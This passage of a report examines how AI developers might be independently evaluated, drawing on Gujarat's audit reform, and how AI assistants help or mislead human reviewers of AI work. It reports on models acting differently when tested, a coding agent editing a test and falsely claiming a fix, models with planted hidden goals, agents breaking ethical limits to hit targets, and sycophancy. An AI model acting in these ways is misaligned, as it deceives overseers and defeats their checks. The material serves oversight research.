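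The most prominent proposal from a developer is an outline for federal legislation that Anthropic's chief executive published in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic.

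Anthropic has voluntarily begun to bring in such evaluators, and six people from METR now work in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Such evaluators can see how a developer trains a model and question the developer's staff, which an auditor who visits three times a year can't do. But they also spend every day among the people whose work they judge, which leaves them open to moral seduction.

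Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in public confidence in the technology.

Legislative proposals often let developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors, because developers now select the firms that do outside assessments. Of these proposals,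 this is the closest to the Gujarat system.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Current practice with frontier models | How a developer or government could copy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Developers choose their evaluators | A clearinghouse picks from a list of accredited ones |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR took no fee for its October assessment | All developers pay into a fund, or the government pays |
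| Back-checks | METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports | A different evaluator repeats a random sample of tests |
| Pay for accuracy | No common standard for how evaluators should report | The fund pays more to evaluators who find flaws planted in test models |

The last column contains suggestions based on the Gujarat study, not terms of any bill. Placing evaluators inside the labs gives them better access, but Gujarat's auditors already had access. The problem in Gujarat was that plants chose and paid their own auditors, which better access alone would not have solved.

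### Objections to copying Gujarat

There may not be enough qualified assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. But only a few organizations can assess a frontier model, and the companies that need assessing compete to hire the people who know how. Two people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows that assessors paid from a central pool can still have a future employer to please, though it doesn't make the document biased.

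Money might relieve the shortage of evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A government could also run the tests itself, which is more practical with about five frontier developers than with thousands of factories. But if the law lets a developer release its model once a deadline passes, the testing requirement has force only if the agency has enough staff to finish in time. Even with only three qualified evaluators, random assignment would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

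Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle, because an assessor who works for several developers could leak one company's methods to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious people or competitors, but that evaluators can study it privately and publish their reasoned conclusions. The company also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially.

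An outside evaluator can make a company's redacted report more trustworthy by reviewing the redactions as well as the report. METR (2026) did this in March, when it read the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions were justified. Readers still have to trust METR, but its review gives them a check on Anthropic's decisions about what to remove.

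The hardest problem is that AI has nothing as easy to measure as smoke from a chimney. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar pollution readings, so a large difference suggests somebody made a mistake or lied. But two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and a back-check that only adds a second opinion can't show which of them was right. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Letting evaluators in is also not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates.

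A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Audits in Gujarat had a mild version of this problem, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and plants could reduce their emissions for the day. Unannounced back-checks helped. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine logs of ordinary use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test.

Some AI behavior can still be measured. Records can show whether an agent edited a test and then told the user that it had fixed the bug, so two careful reviewers should usually agree about it. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who runs an AI company, calls for public, standardized tests, which would make it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's work. Evaluators can also practice on models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model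 to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had much less access to the model, did not. A clearinghouse could score evaluators on exercises like this, much as Gujarat scored its auditors against back-checks. A good score would show that an evaluator can find planted faults, which may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

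A poorly designed assessment system could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Gujarat's old system protected companies in this way for years by giving official-looking records of compliance to plants that broke the law.

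## Can an AI assistant show reviewers what they would miss?

An AI assistant can show reviewers flaws they would otherwise miss, but it can also lead them to accept its mistakes. AI critics have found more errors in code than paid human reviewers did. But when an assistant gives a written argument for its verdict, people tend to follow the verdict more often without becoming more accurate. Some of the experiments below test oversight directly, because participants checked AI systems' answers or code. In others, participants screened proposals or analyzed data with AI advice, so applying those results to overseers is an inference. None of the experiments tested whether an assistant corrects motivated blindness or ethical fading.

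### What an assistant could add

In AI-assisted review, an AI system points out, summarizes or argues about another system's behavior, and a person decides. The assistant has no shares or career to protect, but the company that builds it has a stake and chooses its training examples. The company's engineers might complain whenever the assistant wrongly flags their agent's work, while nobody complains about the false reports it misses, because nobody knows about them. If the company then retrains the assistant to reduce complaints, the assistant will become more lenient, even though nobody intended it. This is plausible, but researchers have not measured it.

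An assistant doesn't tire either. If it starts fresh on each case, it will examine the four-hundredth action of the day in much the same way it examined the first. It may still do worse on a very long log than on a short one, and the person who reads its findings will get tired.

An assistant can also check whether the agent's report is true for every item, however long the queue is. But the reviewer may not want to know. In an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans with an AI system's advice. They could read an explanation that might have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the advice. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment. Reviewers could avoid an assistant's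 findings in the same way if they had to click a link to see them.

Finally, an assistant can compare each version of an agent with the first one, using thousands of old cases that no reviewer could remember. But the assistant is also a model that its developer will update. If the new version is more lenient, agents will be held to a lower standard even though nobody changed the rule. To detect this, the company would have to keep the old assistant or have the new one judge the old cases again.

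### How many flaws do AI critics find?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and helped mainly by filtering out reports of bugs that did not exist.

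These experiments closely resemble the work of an AI reviewer, but they used old models, and current ones probably find more. A newer study compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, also favored reviews written by Claude across 132 decided comparisons, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). The study measured which reviews people and models preferred. It did not count missed errors or false alarms, so the preferred reviews might be clearer or more thorough without catching more of the errors that matter.

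Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that a person and an AI system together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person usually lowered accuracy where the AI system was better, while adding the AI system raised accuracy where people were better. A company therefore needs to know which is better at each kind of case before it decides how to combine them.

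False alarms matter as much as detection. Suppose a coding agent takes 2,000 actions a week and reports falsely on 40 of them, and an assistant flags 80% of the false reports and 5% of the honest ones.

| | False reports | Honest reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 32 | 98 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 1,862 | 1,870 |

Three out of four flags are wrong, although the assistant seems accurate on both counts. A reviewer who checks only the flagged actions, at three minutes each, needs six and a half hours a week instead of a hundred. But after dozens of false alarms the reviewer may start to dismiss the flags, and nobody looks at the eight false reports the assistant missed. If the assistant wrongly flagged only 1% of honest reports, about 60% of its flags would be right. A developer that advertises only the detection rate leaves out the false alarm rate, which affects whether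 people will keep reading the flags.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can reliably check AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple methods and reexamined an earlier success.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy would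 beat both the people and the model alone without anyone judging the model's arguments, but it would stop working once the model knew more than the person about everything.

The transcripts can't prove this explanation. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. On a second test, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, conversation length made no difference to accuracy.

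Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who could question GPT-3.5 before choosing between two answers. People who used the model freely got 69% right, and a second group who also read the model's arguments for each answer got 73%. The model alone got 75%.

In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into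 its answer.

The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, not a significant difference (p = .19). GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer and skipping the research.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. One explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes.

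Gaining confidence after a search can be reasonable, because an answer that survives an honest check deserves a little more trust. But people who weigh evidence correctly should not, on average, grow surer of wrong answers, since they should find contrary evidence more often when an answer is wrong. Participants did gain less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research had some value. The study also included only twelve wrong answers, on subjects that most participants didn't know well enough to recognize a contradiction.

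The help itself was poor. Experts who examined the twelve wrong answers thought that only 39% of GPT-4's guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right one. GPT-4 had also given the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tried. A more capable assistant, or reviewers who know the field, might get better results.

A reviewer who reads "the bug is fixed" before opening the log is in much the same position as these participants. The reviewer knows the agent is usually right, so a quick look that turns up nothing strange will seem to confirm the fix.

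### Written reasons and deference

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures, in which 228 people screened 48 real proposals on health equity. Of the screeners, 72 worked or judged for the program and 156 were students. Each worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject, or the recommendation with written reasons. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per proposal.

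| Share of decisions that matched GPT-4's | No AI help | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |

The recommendation itself accounted for most of the screeners' deference to GPT-4. Its reasons added most when it rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, where screeners who saw them followed it 12 percentage points more often. Overall, GPT-4 swayed experts and students about equally. Screeners who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds, but they may have clicked more because they already doubted the verdict.

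Agreement with the AI doesn't by itself show that decisions got worse. The later conference paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than unaided screening, but that written reasons added no further improvement. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because screeners who saw reasons rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have kept. In both versions, reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI without making their decisions more accurate.

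This effect may be useful in AI oversight, because a written case for rejection makes people stricter, and strictness does less harm than approving a dangerous action. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the researchers name compliance and fraud checks as settings where this might help. But a reviewer who rejects sound work because an assistant argued well is still wrong, and a team that has this happen often will want to switch the assistant off.

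Other recent experiments have mostly found that explanations raise trust more reliably than accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that narrative explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI but did not make people more accurate. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI system's mistakes when it gave explanations and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence score. That contrast is uncertain because, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the revised paper found no significant difference across the four kinds of help it compared (p = .055) and concluded that none works best everywhere.

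The most striking evidence of deference comes from professionals. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to estimate the effect of a farm advice program with Claude Code's help and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis included four choices between two defensible options, such as which statistical method to use. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent also had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

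The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They resemble the E-Settle advisers, who knew about their bias but greatly underestimated it.

Analysts who followed the agent in this experiment made no error, since both options were reasonable, and they may have found its arguments good. The effect on the final recommendation was also uncertain (17 percentage points, p = .069), and the team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. A coin flip set the agent's preference, but if a developer's commercial interest set it instead, the same honest-sounding arguments could bias people's verdicts in the developer's favor while they believed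 they had decided for themselves.

### Do AI reviewers have similar failures?

Models used as judges tend to favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could often recognize its own summaries, and that models which recognized their own work better also favored it more. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but that some bias remained when the answers were wrong. Researchers already take precautions against this bias. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used an AI judge from a different provider than the model whose texts it judged, and had two people relabel a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

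An AI assistant from a different provider may still make the same mistakes as the model under review. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

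Wording can change a model's moral verdict too. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models the same moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice flipped when the researchers reversed the question. An AI reviewer with this bias could answer "no" both to "Should we accept this work?" and to "Should we reject it?" A company can easily check for this by asking both questions about the same cases. It could also call an edited test "reward hacking" in one copy of a case and "cheating" in another, then compare the verdicts.

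Performance targets can also lead AI models to disregard ethical limits. Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 12 models a series of workplace tasks with a performance target. Nine of the 12 broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 30% to 50% of the scenarios. When later asked to judge these actions, the models often classed them as unethical. The study did not test AI reviewers, but one with a target for cleared cases might behave similarly.

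This looks like ethical fading, but it may have a different cause. A person preoccupied with a deadline may stop thinking about honesty. A model may fully represent the constraint and still pursue the target because training rewarded that, or it may handle judging and acting as unrelated tasks. Self-preference may also have different causes in people and models. People favor their own side partly because they have collected arguments for it, whereas Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had not systematically tested whether theories of why people obey rules also describe language models.

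The remedy for a reviewer's bias depends on its cause. Taking away a human evaluator's shares might reduce bias from a financial stake, but a model owns no shares. If an AI assistant prefers familiar text, rewriting an agent's report in another style before the assistant reads it might reduce that preference. The same rewriting would not reduce the bias of a human reviewer with a stake in the result.

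An assistant can also pick up its users' failings. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an argument about research ethics committees, warns that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. If a company trains its assistant on how often reviewers accept its advice, and the reviewers want to clear the queue, the assistant will learn to recommend approval.

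### Five rules for an assistant

Reviewers should make their own judgment before they see the assistant's. Experiments on AI advice moderately support this, since people relied less on wrong answers when the design made them think before accepting the advice. But Herdağdelen and colleagues found that a first opinion is weak protection. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favored the other option. A written first judgment is still useful because it lets the company see how often the assistant changes a reviewer's mind and whether the changes are improvements.

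The assistant should show evidence before it gives a verdict, a recommendation with reasonable but indirect support. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* explains that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself. A reviewer can compare two lines of changed code with one sentence of the agent's report in seconds, but checking 200 words of argument takes as long as checking the work. An assistant's account of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that a model's reasoning text may not reflect how it reached its answer.

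Evidence for having the assistant argue both sides is mixed. In a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), people answering questions about stories they could not read got 88% right after two AI systems argued for opposite answers, compared with 60% without help. Recchia and colleagues' one-round version did not beat the model alone, and they knew of no published test in which such a method had beaten a leading model that gave human judges its own best answer. Arguing both sides could also give a reviewer who recommended the agent and wants to approve its work a well-written excuse to do so, along with the objection. The method is therefore useful for questions of judgment, but not for whether the agent's report is true.

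Using an assistant from a different developer is well supported as protection against self-preference. Plain reasoning also supports it as protection against the developer's interest. But Kim and colleagues found that different models make similar errors, which limits how much this can achieve, and agreement between two assistants is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two unrelated witnesses.

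The company should also test the assistant on cases with deliberately planted flaws. This recommendation doesn't depend on psychological theory, because without known answers nobody can tell a useful assistant from a persuasive one. The test has to include the reviewer, who may do worse with the assistant's help even if the assistant finds most flaws on its own.

### The coding agent with an assistant

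In the protocol for the edited test, the reviewer would first write a sentence on what the agent did. An assistant from another developer would then show the old test, the new test and the agent's claim side by side, without comment, and the reviewer would answer whether the claim is true.

The assistant waits until then to give the case for and against the edit. The old test might have contained a mistake, which would justify changing the test but not reporting a repair that never happened. The reviewer decides, and the tool records the first judgment, the assistant's verdict and the final decision.

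The company can also work out which questions a person should answer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied a similar problem in the review of scientific papers, where an AI system scores every aspect of a paper and people can check only a few. In their simplest model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is roughly β² × V, where V is the variation in people's judgments that the AI scores fail to predict, and β is how strongly that variation affects the final decision. A person can add little if the AI system always scores one point too high, because anyone can subtract the point, but can add a great deal if it gives nearly every paper the same score, because those scores predict little of the variation in people's judgments.

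On 3,408 conference papers, human judgments on three of ten aspects predicted the overall score almost as well as judgments on all ten. The researchers used software to extract these judgments from existing reviews, so the method might work less well in live use. For the coding agent, an assistant can probably tell as reliably as a person whether a test changed. But its opinion on whether the change was justified may vary too little between cases to be useful, so the reviewer should spend the three minutes on that question.

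To test the arrangement, the company could randomly assign its seeded cases to reviewers alone, the assistant alone, or reviewers with the assistant. Each group should include honest test edits, as any set of seeds should, and cases where the assistant is wrong, because those show whether reviewers still check for themselves.

If reviewers with the assistant catch fewer false reports than reviewers alone, the company should remove the assistant's verdict and keep the side-by-side evidence. If reviewers with the assistant do no better than the assistant alone, they add little on this kind of case and could spend their time on the actions the assistant did not flag. The company should also have reviewers check some cases without AI help, because a reviewer who can no longer find an edited test unaided can't tell when the assistant has missed one. Cramer's *AI's impact on cognitive ability*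 describes MIT research on spotting fake news in which people who let AI do more of the thinking were less capable on their own.
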